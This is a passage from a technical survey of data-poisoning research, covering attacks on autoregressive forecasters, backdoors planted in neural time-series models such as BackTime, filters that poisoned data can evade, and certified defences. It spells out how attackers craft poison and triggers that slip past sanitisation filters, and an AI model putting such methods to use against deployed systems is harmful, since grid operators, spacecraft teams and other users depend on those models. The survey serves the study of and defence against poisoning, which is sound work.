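Changing c alters three of the four rows, two where it is an input and one where it is the value to predict. Jagielski and colleagues had already optimised inputs and target values together in a 2018 attack on regression, so Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues aren't quite right to say that earlier attacks changed only one or the other. The attack here is new because the same number appears in several places and has to change in all of them at once.

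A very short series shows why this matters. Let the profits be 4, 2 and 1, and let the model predict each as θ times the one before. Least squares gives

θ = (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(4² + 2²) = 0.5.

Raising the middle value slightly increases θ at a rate of 0.2 per unit through the row where it is the value to predict, and decreases θ at a rate of 0.05 per unit through the row where it is the input. The net rate is 0.15, so changing the value from 2 to 2.2 should raise θ to about 0.53, and refitting gives 0.528. An attacker who considered only the first effect would have expected 0.54.

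Alfeld and colleagues handle the general case with the chain rule. If the attacker wants the weights θ_target, the slope of the attacker's loss is the product of three factors:

(θ̂ − θ_target)ᵀ × (response of θ̂ to each table entry) × (response of each table entry to the series).

The middle factor is the derivative −H⁻¹M from the optimality conditions, which Mei and Zhu had also used. The last factor contains only zeros and ones, which mark where each value of the series appears in the table. Keeping the factors separate helps when the forecaster processes the data in other ways before fitting, for example by adding powers of the inputs, because the attacker then only has to replace or add a factor. The search starts from small random changes, follows the gradient, shrinks the changes whenever they exceed the budget, and refits the model after every step.

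The experiments used 100 artificial series of 100 values each. A stable model of order 7 generated each series, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The targets were sets of weights at three distances from those the forecaster would have learned without an attack. The budget limited the size of δ, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table gives the attacker's average loss, which is half the squared distance between the learned weights and the target. The first row follows from that definition.

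| Budget | Target at distance 1.294 | Target at distance 1.399 | Target at distance 1.514 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.837 | 0.979 | 1.146 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.573 | 0.722 |
| 0.5 | 0.369 | 0.545 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.502 | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.580 |

Alfeld and colleagues report that even with the smallest budget, the attack moved the model 0.911 closer to the nearest targets on average. They got this figure by subtracting the loss from the distance, but these are different quantities, and the subtraction gives 0.901. A loss of 0.393 corresponds to a distance of about 0.89, so the attack moved the model about 0.4 closer.

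They were also surprised that the loss rises so much faster than the distance to the target, and suspected an unknown cause. The squaring seems to explain most of it. With the smallest budget, the attack removes between 0.41 and 0.44 of the loss at all three distances, so the remaining loss rises about as much as it would have without an attack.

Even the corrected effect looks suspiciously large. A budget of 0.25 spread evenly over 100 values changes each by 0.025, a small fraction of the noise. For a model of order 1 with the same noise and series length, the derivative gives a shift of only about 0.035. Some combinations of seven weights are easier to move than a single weight, which could explain part of the gap. It is also odd that the first 0.25 of budget would cut the loss by more than half while eight times as much would add so little. Measuring the loss without an attack in the same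 experiment would have shown whether the starting distances were right.

### Steering the forecasts day by day

The attacker in Alfeld, Zhu and Barford's 2016 paper sees all the past values and changes them together. They left for later the case of an attacker who must act as each value appears and can't go back. Chen and Zhu took up that case in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2020. Their attacker changes the world the forecaster observes, as the owner of the paper mill would by actually using more power, and each change carries over into later values. The forecaster's weights stay fixed, so this attack is exploratory as well, although it uses the same kind of control theory as the attacks on online learners.

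In a two-day example, the environment keeps 80 per cent of its value each day, and the attacker adds a push. The forecaster predicts that tomorrow's value will equal today's. The value starts at 0, and the attacker wants both forecasts to be 1. The attacker's loss for each day is the squared distance between the forecast and 1, plus the square of the push.

The way to solve this is to start from the last day. Whatever the value x₁ is after the first push, the best second push is (1 − 0.8x₁)/2, which leaves a cost of (1 − 0.8x₁)²/2. The attacker then chooses the first push, which equals x₁, to minimise

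(x₁ − 1)² + x₁² + (1 − 0.8x₁)²/2.

A push of about 0.60 minimizes the attacker's total objective, at 0.655. A greedy attacker who ignores the second day pushes by only 0.5, which gives a total of 0.68.

The best second push is a linear function of the current value, and the remaining cost is a quadratic function of it. The same is true for every earlier day, however long the attack. The linear-quadratic regulator, the standard method for such problems, can therefore work backwards and compute one linear rule per day. Random disturbances with an average of zero raise the expected cost but don't change the rules.

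If the environment or the forecaster is nonlinear, the backward calculation is no longer exact. Chen and Zhu then use model predictive control, replanning after every push as Zhang and colleagues' attacker did. To make each plan, the attacker starts with a provisional one, solves a linear-quadratic approximation of the problem around it, and repeats this with the new plan until the plan settles. An attacker who doesn't know the models must first estimate them from observations. Chen and Zhu demonstrated their attacks on artificial and real data, and compared them with a greedy attack and no attack by how well each met the attacker's objective.

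An attack on a model's inputs can also poison its training. A forecaster who refits the model every month will eventually train on the manipulated values, which then affect the weights too. The attacker didn't choose the values for that purpose and can't be sure that their effect on the weights will help the attack.

### Checking one value

A forecaster may be able to verify some inputs independently. In *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks* (2017), Alfeld, Zhu and Barford ask which day's value to check if there is only time for one. They assume that the attacker knows the model and which day will be checked, and can't lie about that day's value.

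The forecaster doesn't know what the attacker wants. The researchers prove that preparing for the worst possible attacker is the same as preparing for one who wants the largest possible error. For a linear model, that error is Mδ whatever the true values are, so the forecaster can choose the day in advance.

In their example, the forecaster predicts Friday's price by multiplying Thursday's by 1.5 and subtracting Wednesday's, then predicts Saturday's in the same way from Friday's and Thursday's. An error of 1 in Wednesday's price changes the two forecasts by −1 and −1.5, and an error of 1 in Thursday's changes them by 1.5 and 1.25. Suppose the squares of the attacker's changes can add up to at most 1. If the forecaster checks Wednesday's price, the attacker can still cause a squared error of 1.5² + 1.25² ≈ 3.8 by changing Thursday's. Checking Thursday's price instead is better because it limits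 the squared error to 1² + 1.5² = 3.25. With no check, the attacker can cause a squared error of about 6.9 by raising one price and lowering the other.

Alfeld and colleagues applied the method to models of order 5 for ten futures markets, including gold, silver and the Russian rouble. Checking the best day reduced the worst squared error by between 78 and more than 97 per cent, which is a reduction of about 53 to 83 per cent in the error itself.

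In all ten markets, the best day to check was the last one, which also had the largest weight, so a trader who always checked the latest price would have made the right choice. Neither property is a reliable guide in general. Among 10,000 random stable models, checking the last day was best in about 49 per cent of cases, and checking the day with the largest weight was best in about 55 per cent. In 24 per cent, neither was best. However, the random models may have little in common with real markets.

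The calculation is quick because the attacker's limit and the forecaster's loss are both quadratic. If the attacker can instead change each value by up to a fixed amount, finding the worst attack is NP-hard in general. The method protects only the inputs of a trained model, so it gives no guarantee about a model that has learned from false data.

### Neural forecasters under attack at deployment

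Forecasting systems increasingly use neural networks. Electricity demand forecasts are an obvious target because grid operators use them to schedule power plants. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of theory and practice, reports that widely used demand models fail under large attacks on their data. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and colleagues altered the inputs of demand forecasts with very little knowledge of the model. On a standard 14-node test grid, the resulting forecasts were highly likely to force operators to cut off some customers.

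*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a neural forecaster only when the forecaster is confident and the expected error is largest. It increased the prediction error by a factor of up to 2.42 while attacking fewer than 10 per cent of time steps. Like the 2016 attack, it does not interfere with training.

### Backdoors

Poisoning a neural forecaster's training data usually means planting a backdoor. The model forecasts normally until its input contains a certain pattern, the trigger, and then produces a forecast chosen by the attacker. The attack is causative because the model learns this response from poisoned data, but the attacker also has to insert the trigger into the live data.

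In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe their attack as the first backdoor for forecasts of several related series, such as traffic at many points of a road network. At selected times in the training data, they overwrite four steps with a trigger and the next seven with the target pattern, so that the model learns to forecast the pattern after the trigger. They choose the times where a clean model forecasts worst, because a preliminary test showed that backdoors are easiest to implant there.

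A small neural network generates each trigger from the values just before it, since an attacker who manipulates live data can't know the later ones. Finding a good generator is again a two-level problem, because its triggers have to work on a model that has trained on them. Lin and colleagues alternate between training a stand-in forecaster on the poisoned data and improving the generator against it. They cap the triggers' size and favour ones whose values add up to about zero, so that the triggers resemble ordinary fluctuations.

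In the main experiments, Lin and colleagues poisoned 3 per cent of the time points in 30 per cent of the series. Each injection overwrites 11 steps, so if none overlap, the attack changes a third of all time steps and about 10 per cent of all values.

The table gives averages over three types of forecaster. The first pair of columns shows the error on clean inputs. The others show the distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern, where lower is better for the attacker. Lin and colleagues measured the clean model's distance without a trigger.

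| Data set | Clean error, clean model | Clean error, BackTime | Distance, clean model | Distance, random trigger | Distance, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (PEMS03) | 17.27 | 18.23 | 35.62 | 21.99 | 17.52 |
| Traffic (PEMS04) | 24.34 | 22.60 | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 |
| Traffic (PEMS08) | 19.30 | 19.67 | 40.66 | 34.69 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 12.75 | 8.43 | 94.43 | 23.76 | 15.49 |
| Electricity transformers (ETTm1) | 1.25 | 1.14 | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.41 |

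BackTime greatly reduces the gap between the forecasts and the attacker's pattern without making ordinary forecasts much worse. However, on four of the five data sets, a random trigger achieves at least three quarters of that reduction. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from planting any trigger followed by the pattern, and optimising the trigger adds less. On the weather data, ordinary forecasts were a third more accurate after poisoning. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused this improvement, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

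Lin and colleagues trained two anomaly detectors on clean data, but both barely detected the poison. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Later attacks relax BackTime's limits. *BadTime* (2025) extends the attack from 12-step forecasts to 720-step ones. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) allows a delay between the trigger and the target pattern. In a traffic test it got closer to its targets than BackTime, but for each of the two pattern shapes, one of the simple baselines did almost as well. *Mind the Intention* (2026) chooses backdoors by how much they harm the operation of a local power network, since a large forecasting error doesn't necessarily lead to a costly decision.

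In a simpler kind of backdoor, the model learns to repeat the trigger. In the competition *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025), the organisers added pairs of identical patterns to spacecraft measurements at regular intervals. A model trained on these data forecasts a second copy whenever the first appears in its input. The contestants had to recover the hidden patterns from the poisoned models. The organisers warn that such false forecasts could repeatedly send a spacecraft into its emergency mode.

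Defences from image classification transfer poorly to forecasting. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 of them and found two main reasons. Filters that assess a stretch of data as a whole miss poison that affects only some of the series. Methods that flag examples with unusual training losses fail because poisoned stretches soon have much the same loss as clean ones. Retraining on data known to be clean helped somewhat, but an operator may not have such data.

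Their own defence evaluates each series separately. It starts training on the parts that look most reliable and gradually adds more. Against BackTime on the PEMS03 traffic data, it increased the distance to the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3, compared with 22.4 for the best existing defence. Ordinary forecasts became only slightly worse. With a random trigger, the distance rose from 17.8 to 104.7.

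These distances don't show whether the forecasts became correct again. A model unaffected by the trigger would forecast the true values, which are a fixed distance from the attacker's pattern. A forecast further from the pattern than that would be less accurate, yet it would score as better protection. Researchers would also have to compare the defended model's forecasts with the values that would have occurred without the triggers to find out whether it is safe to use while someone is inserting them.

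## Defences and what can be proved about them

Claims about defences against poisoning come in three strengths. The weakest is that a defence stopped the attacks its designers tried. RONI, for example, caught every dictionary-attack message in its tests but missed most of the focused-attack messages. A stronger claim is that a defence withstood attacks designed to get past it, although a cleverer attacker might still succeed. The strongest is a certificate, which is a proven upper limit on the damage that any attack within a stated budget can do.

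### Removing examples far from their class centre

Most of this research concerns data sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training. The reasoning is that a poisoned example has to differ from honest ones to have much effect, so a filter that removes outliers should catch it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two such filters. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the centres (averages) of the positive and negative examples. The sphere filter keeps an example x with label y if it is close enough to the centre of its class:

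‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y.

The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centres:

|(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y.

The defender sets the limits r and s so that a chosen share of the data falls outside them. Either filter could have removed the crafted point in the earlier four-point example, because that point was 2.4 units from the centre of its labelled class, while the two class centres were only 2 units apart.

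The sphere filter is weak when there are many features, because small deviations add up. If each of 10,000 features varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical clean example lies about 10 units from its class centre. The sphere's radius has to be at least that large, so an attacker can place a poisoned example 10 units away in a single direction, even if the class centres are only 2 units apart. The slab filter limits movement along the line between the centres but not in other directions.

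### A limit that covers every attack

Suppose an attacker adds εn poisoned examples, D_p, to n honest ones, D_c, and every poisoned example must lie in F, the set that the filter accepts. Steinhardt and his co-authors derive their certificate in four steps.

1. With enough data and suitable regularisation, the average loss on new data is close to the average loss on the honest training data.
2. Adding the loss on the poisoned examples can only increase the total, because the hinge loss is never negative.
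3. If the filter doesn't remove honest examples that matter, training minimises this total. The attacker wants the minimum to be as high as possible, so the worst case is

M = max over D_p in F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p).

4. An attacker who chooses after seeing the model does at least as well as one who chooses first. Against a fixed model, the best attack consists of copies of the single accepted example with the highest loss. Therefore

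M ≤ min over θ of U(θ), where U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

The two-level problem is now an ordinary minimisation, which is convex if the loss is convex. An approximate solution is enough, because U(θ) is an upper bound on M for any θ. A bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error rate, since every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

For example, take 100 honest points, half at +1 with positive labels and half at −1 with negative labels. The classifier is f(x) = wx, without regularisation, and the attacker adds three points, so ε = 0.03. If the filter accepts only points within 0.5 of their class centre, every accepted point has zero loss at w = 2, so U is zero and no attack can do any damage.

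If the filter instead accepts points within 2 of their centre, the attacker can place a positive label at −1. At w = 1, this point has a loss of 2 and the honest points have none, so U = 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. No other w gives a lower value, so the certificate limits the error rate to 6 per cent. But three such points cause no errors, because training still chooses w = 1. The 0.06 is entirely loss on the poisoned points, and the certificate is close to the real damage only when the model fits those points well.

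### One algorithm for the limit and the attack

Steinhardt and colleagues minimise U with an algorithm that also constructs an attack. It starts with θ = 0 and repeats the following steps εn times.

1. Find the accepted example with the highest loss under the current model, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U(θ), and keep the lowest value found so far.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction that reduces U.

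The lowest U is an upper limit on M. Training on the honest data plus the collected examples gives a lower limit, because the attacker could use those examples. For a convex loss, the gap between the two limits is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is how much worse its models did per step than the best single model chosen in hindsight. This average shrinks as the number of steps grows. If the gap is small, no attack covered by M can do much better than the collected examples.

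All of this assumes a fixed filter, which the poison can't influence. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an "oracle" filter that knows the true class centres. A real defender usually has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison, which makes the filter data-dependent. The attacker can then influence the filter as well as the model, so the best attack may no longer consist of copies of one point, and the guarantee of a small gap no longer holds.

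The more poison there is, the farther it can sit from the true centre of its class and still pass the sphere filter. For a rough calculation, suppose the classes are equally large and all the poison carries the same label and sits at one point, a distance D from the true centre. With ε = 0.3, poison makes up 37.5 per cent of its class and moves the estimated centre 0.375D towards itself, so a filter of radius r accepts it up to D = 1.6r. With ε = 0.03, the limit is only 1.06r.

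The experiments trained SVMs on four data sets: 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 (MNIST-1-7), the 1,800 images of dogs and fish that Koh and Liang used (Dogfish), 4,137 emails from the Enron spam data, and 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDB. The table leaves out the Enron emails, which were easier to attack than the images when the filter used the true centres.

| Data set | Centres used by the filter | Poison, relative to honest data | Error without poison | Error under the strongest attack tested |
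|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | Estimated from poisoned data | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |

With the true centres and 30 per cent poison, the certified limits were 7 per cent error for MNIST-1-7 and 10 per cent for Dogfish. These limits also cover an attacker with 3 per cent poison, because the limit falls as the proportion of poison falls. A single crafted image did more damage in 2012, but that SVM had only 100 training images and no filter. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the filter rather than the larger training set.

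Estimating the centres from poisoned data made the filter much weaker. On MNIST-1-7, the attack shifted one centre, which rotated the slab and let poisoned points through on the far side of the other class. With 5 per cent poison or less, both image data sets were still safe, and the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12.

The IMDB result is the most worrying, because the attack nearly doubled the error with 750 poisoned reviews even though the filter used the true class centres. The data have 89,527 features, one for each distinct word, and most are irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. These irrelevant features make the filter accept points farther from the centres without moving the classes apart. The certificate is also loose for text because it allows fractional word counts, which no real review can have. This leaves a large gap between the certified limit and the best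 attack found.

The certificate applies only to average error. It doesn't rule out targeted attacks such as Koh and Liang's, because an error on one test image hardly affects an average.

### Poison that passes the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested attacks against five filters. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The third removed examples with a high loss under a model trained on all the data, and the fourth removed examples far from their five nearest neighbours. The fifth looked for examples outside the main directions of variation, much like the PCA network monitor. None of the existing attacks the researchers tried got past these filters, so the filters met the weakest of the three standards.

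The new attacks evaded all of these defences. With 3 per cent poisoned data, they raised an SVM's error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron spam data and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB.

One of their methods was to put the poisoned examples close together. An outlier test compares each example with the rest of the data, including the other poisoned examples. If the attacker puts six copies in one place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter keeps them all, however far they are from the clean data. A model trained on all the data also tends to fit a group of copies more closely than a single outlier, which lowers the copies' loss and gets them past the loss filter. A group of copies can also create its own direction of variation, as chaff did in the network monitor.

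An attacker can poison a two-class SVM with copies of just two distinct examples, one for each label, without weakening the attack, if the set of examples the filter accepts is convex for each class. The hinge loss is linear wherever it is above zero, so a poisoned example with a positive label shifts the weights in proportion to its feature vector x. Ten such examples at different points therefore have the same effect as ten copies of their average. The average also passes the filter, because a convex set contains the averages of its points.

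The sphere and slab filters are harder to defeat this way, because 3 per cent poison hardly moves the class centres. To attack them, Koh and colleagues constrained the poison to stay within the filters' limits. They also found a faster way to solve the attacker's problem. The attacker first picks a decoy, a model with high test error but low training error, and then uses the KKT conditions to find poisoned examples that make training produce a model close to it. On the Enron data, this took 27 seconds, while a gradient attack took almost five hours to reach 17 per cent error.

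The attacker in these experiments knew the honest training data, the test data and the training method, and could choose labels. When the attacker did not have the test data, the strongest attack on Enron still caused 19 per cent error. The loss filter reduced the damage considerably when the defender trained with a different loss from the one the attacker expected. The study considered only automatic filters, and a person who looked at the data might notice the groups of nearly identical messages.

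Stronger regularisation sometimes made the attacks more effective, because the model then couldn't fit both the poison and the honest data. Demontis and colleagues had found the opposite, but in tests without filters and with few training examples relative to the number of features. Regularisation limits the effect of a single point, which matters most when there is little data, but it is not a dependable defence against many coordinated points.

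The new attacks are consistent with the certificates. They succeeded on data sets for which nobody had proved a low limit on the damage, and were less damaging on MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish.

### When filters protect an online learner

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, ask when a filter can stop an attacker from steering a model that learns from a stream. Their learner is logistic regression with one gradient step per accepted example:

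w ← w + η · yx / (1 + exp(y w·x)).

Each example therefore pushes the model in the direction yx, by an amount that depends on how badly the model fits it. In the first part of the study, the attacker knows the whole stream, can insert examples anywhere and wants the final model to equal a chosen target.

An attacker can poison the model quickly if the filter accepts short pushes straight towards the target. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the required precision, so each halving of the remaining error takes roughly the same number of examples. No attack can reach the target if all accepted pushes lie in a convex set that contains no vector pointing straight at the target. This is because the model's total movement is a positive multiple of a weighted average of the pushes, and that average must also lie in the set.

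| Defence | Rapid poisoning works if | No attack reaches the target if |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the length of x | Always | Never |
| Independent labelling | Short pushes towards the target get the label the attacker needs | A convex set contains all possible pushes and misses the target's direction |
| Distance from the class centre | The limit is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer centre | Both classes push away from the target and the limit is small enough |
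| Slab | The slab of either class contains the origin | Neither slab contains the origin and the attacker wants to move against the direction that separates the classes |

The origin matters because a filter that accepts it generally accepts short examples in every direction. For the two filters based on centres, Wang and his co-authors assume that the defender calculated the centres from clean data before the stream began.

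Independent labelling can fail even when every label is correct. Suppose the true class depends only on whether the first feature is positive, and the current model is w = (1, 0). An attacker submits the example (0.02, 1), which is correctly labelled positive. Repeating this example pushes the model towards (1.1, 5), which tilts its boundary by 78 degrees. The attacker can't make the first weight negative this way, because every correctly labelled example increases it.

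In experiments on four data sets, the slab filter resisted poisoning over the widest range of settings, in some cases while keeping 70 to 80 per cent of the honest examples. The boundaries between success and failure didn't always match the predicted ones, partly because the attacks had between 80 and 200 examples and the theory doesn't specify how many examples "rapid" poisoning requires. Bunching the poison, as Koh and colleagues did, didn't work because this method doesn't account for how the model changes from one example to the next.

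The second part of the study lets the attacker add examples only at fixed positions in the stream and measures errors on honest examples throughout. The attack's success then depends on how quickly the learner recovers, as two constructed cases show. In both, the attacker adds one example for every ten honest ones.

In the easy case, the input is either +1 or −1 and its sign is the correct label. If the weight is 0 and the learning rate is 1, a poisoned example lowers the weight to −0.5. The model then misclassifies the next honest example, but training on that example raises the weight by 0.62 to 0.12, which makes the model correct again. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10 per cent of the honest examples.

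In the hard case, there are 10,000 features and each honest example contains only one, so it corrects only one weight. A poisoned example can shift all 10,000 weights by up to 0.01 each. On average, about 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between one honest example containing a given feature and the next. The attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

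The real data followed the same pattern. With 10 per cent poison, errors were lowest on a medical data set with nine features and highest on IMDB reviews reduced to 100 features. On the IMDB reviews, attacks that got through weak filters caused more errors than there were poisoned examples. A very strict filter didn't help, because it also removed the unpoisoned examples that would have corrected the model. The lowest error rates mostly came from filters that kept 70 or 90 per cent of the stream. Wang and colleagues conclude that the slab filter is often highly effective, but their tests show this only for linear classifiers that start with a clean data set.

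### Limiting time instead of the number of examples

Assuming a poisoning budget of 3 per cent is of little use if an attacker can exceed it by opening more accounts and sending more data. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) therefore limit the attack's timing instead. They measure its earliness, how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration, the time from its first poisoned example to its last. Within that period, the attacker can add or remove any number of examples.

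One defence trains a new model each month on the latest n months of data, and the latest k models vote on every prediction. An attack lasting τ months can affect at most τ + n − 1 of these models. Suppose each model trains on one month of data and, without poisoning, 20 of 24 models vote for the right answer while the other four agree on a wrong one. A seven-month attack can change at most seven votes, so the right answer still wins by at least 13 to 11. If each model trained on three months of data, the guarantee would cover only five months of poisoning, because poison from one month could reach three models.

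Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, which a classifier had to sort into 41 categories. With 24 models, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizeable share of predictions were guaranteed to withstand attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy was barely lower than that of a single model, though the single model got only 54 per cent right.

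Old models suit slow-changing topics better than current events. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the latest year. Adding voters extends the guarantee but also gives older data more influence. The guarantee also covers only the monthly data. All the models used the same pretrained language model to represent the headlines, so poison in that language model could affect every voter at once.

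### An attacker who watches and reacts

A certificate for a fixed data set doesn't cover an attacker who sees how the model responds and chooses the next example accordingly. Bose and colleagues prove a limit for this case, using their model in which each new example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability. Let ℓ(θ) be the damage when the model is θ, and θ′ the model after the next update. For any function V of the model, the long-run average damage is at most

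B = max over θ and permitted attack examples of E[V(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − V(θ).

The damage at each step is therefore at most B + V(θ) − E[V(θ′)]. When these bounds are added over many steps, almost all the V terms cancel, because each model is the result of one update and the starting point of the next. If V is bounded, the remaining V terms become negligible after dividing by the number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses examples, so it covers every adaptive strategy.

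For example, the running estimate from the discussion of streams follows w ← 0.9w + 0.1z, where honest values are 1 and the attacker supplies 5 per cent of the values, none below −10. Let the damage be 1 − w, the amount by which the estimate is too low, and let V(w) = 10(1 − w). The expected next value of z is at least 0.45, and substituting this into the formula cancels w and gives B = 0.55. An attacker who always sends −10 causes exactly this average damage, so an attacker gains nothing here by watching the estimate.

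A good V is harder to find for realistic learners. Bose and colleagues can calculate useful limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, in both cases with regularisation or added noise as the defence. They also tune these defences by choosing settings that keep the combination of ordinary loss and certified worst-case loss low. The limit is a long-run average, so damage can be much greater for short periods. It also assumes a fixed probability of poisoning, which rules out bursts of poison, as does Kloft and Laskov's limit for an attacker with a share of the traffic.

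### Clean reference data and small budgets

The main objection to these guarantees is that they assume what a defender most needs to know. Some require a clean data set, and others hold only if the attacker controls little of the data.

Steinhardt and colleagues concede that their calculation needs the honest data without the poison, which the operator of a live system doesn't have, so they present it as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. This is a reasonable use, but the results can't be assumed to hold for a new system, because they differed so much between MNIST-1-7 and IMDB. Bose and colleagues face the same problem and tune their defence on a collection of possible data distributions, so their guarantee depends on how well that collection represents the real data.

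The clean set for a filter can be small because it is used only to locate two class centres. An operator could check a few hundred examples by hand before opening the system to the public. If honest data later drift, however, the old centres become less accurate, and updating them from the stream lets the attacker influence the filter. The MNIST-1-7 results suggest that this influence is tolerable at 5 per cent poison but not at 30 per cent.

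The second point matters because defences that limit the number of poisoned examples often tolerate very few. Wang and Feizi put the figure at 0.1 per cent of the data set or less in many cases. Their own guarantee avoids this limit. It also doesn't need clean data, because if a seven-month attack can turn one data set into another, a seven-month attack can also turn the second back into the first. An operator with possibly poisoned data can therefore calculate how long a past attack must have lasted to have changed a given prediction.

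These guarantees depend on attackers being unable to set the timestamps on their data. That is plausible when a company records when each example arrives, but less so when it copies data from websites that report their own dates. The guarantees also stop holding if an attack lasts long enough. Even so, an operator can check timestamps much more easily than it can check what share of users are secretly hostile.

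### Why some data sets are harder to poison

Linear models sometimes resist the best known attacks without any defence. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain this in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* by analysing the optimal attack on Gaussian data. They prove that linear learners can be robust if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the set of points the attacker may use is small.

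The earlier example with 100 honest points at +1 and −1 shows why separation and the size of the permitted set matter together. Suppose the attacker adds three points with positive labels at −a. While w is between 0 and 1, the honest points pull it up with an average strength of 1 and the poison points pull it down with a strength of 0.03a. If a is 33, w stays positive and the classifier classifies every honest point correctly, but if a is 34, w becomes negative and it gets them all wrong. If the honest points are at +0.1 and −0.1 instead, their pull is a tenth as strong, and the attack succeeds once a exceeds about 3.3.

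Suya and colleagues report that the separation of the classes, their spread and the set of permitted poisoning points largely explain why the same attacks do much more damage on some benchmark data sets than on others. A defender can most easily change the set of permitted points, by limiting feature values or filtering. The separation and spread depend on the task and the features used to describe it, so choosing better features may protect a linear classifier more than a stricter filter would.

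## What later work on deep networks and language models took over

In 2022, the 2012 paper on attacking SVMs won the Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which goes to a paper from ten years earlier that has had significant impact (ICML, *Test of Time Award*, 2022). According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee called it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning, which researchers now study widely. The University of Liechtenstein, where Pavel Laskov is a professor, says it ranked as the most significant of the 244 papers presented in 2012.

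The paper was early for machine learning, but computer security researchers had already studied poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, cites the 2006 attack on worm signatures and the 2008 attack on SpamBayes as earlier work.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, reran the 2012 attack on the digits 1 and 7 with larger training sets. With the poison kept at 3 per cent of the training data, the attack did less damage as the training set grew. This confirms that the small training set used in 2012 made the attack look stronger than it would be on a larger one. Their own attack on neural networks uses the same derivative, −H⁻¹M, as the earlier attacks on convex models.

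### The attacker model in surveys and official taxonomies

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by when they happen, what harm they do and how specific they are, but Lu and colleagues classify them by the attacker's power, objective and knowledge. They distinguish three levels of knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the training data, the model, the training procedure and the test data. A "training-only" attacker knows all of these except the test data, and a "training-data-only" attacker knows only the training data. The 2012 attack is one of their examples of the middle level, and the 2011 label-flip attack is their example of the lowest.

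Governments now use a similar scheme. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. According to the OECD's AI policy database, the taxonomy covers types of learning method, the stage at which an attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

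NIST describes its terms as consistent with the research literature. The categories are therefore now in official use, but this is not evidence that NIST took them from any one paper, since they were common across the field by 2025.

### Raising the overall error of a deep network

Raising the overall error rate, as the 2012 attack did, is much harder with deep networks. Lu and colleagues tried it on the full MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs with an attack called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), adding poison equal to 3 per cent of the training data. The table compares TGDA with a simple rule for flipping labels. Convolutional networks are neural networks designed for images, and ResNet-18 is a deep one with 18 layers.

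| Model | Error without poison | Error after label flips | Error after TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 7.65% | 9.17% | 10.44% |
| Three-layer network, digits | 1.96% | 2.01% | 3.46% |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.87% | 0.88% | 1.98% |
| Convolutional network, photographs | 30.56% | 31.01% | 34.85% |
| ResNet-18, photographs | 5.05% | 5.21% | 10.59% |

Label flips had almost no effect on the networks. Lu and colleagues conclude that neural networks are generally more robust than logistic regression. This is true of the digits if the increase in error is measured in percentage points. In relative terms, however, TGDA more than doubled the convolutional network's error and raised that of logistic regression by about a third. A user who chose the network for its accuracy might care more about the relative increase.

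Part of the difficulty is computational. Many earlier attacks rely on a convex loss and generate poisoned points one at a time, which is slow when poisoning 3 per cent of the digit training set requires 1,260 images. Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours, or about three months, to attack the convolutional network on digits, and raised its error by only about a tenth of a percentage point. TGDA took 75 hours because it trains a second neural network to generate all the poisoned images together.

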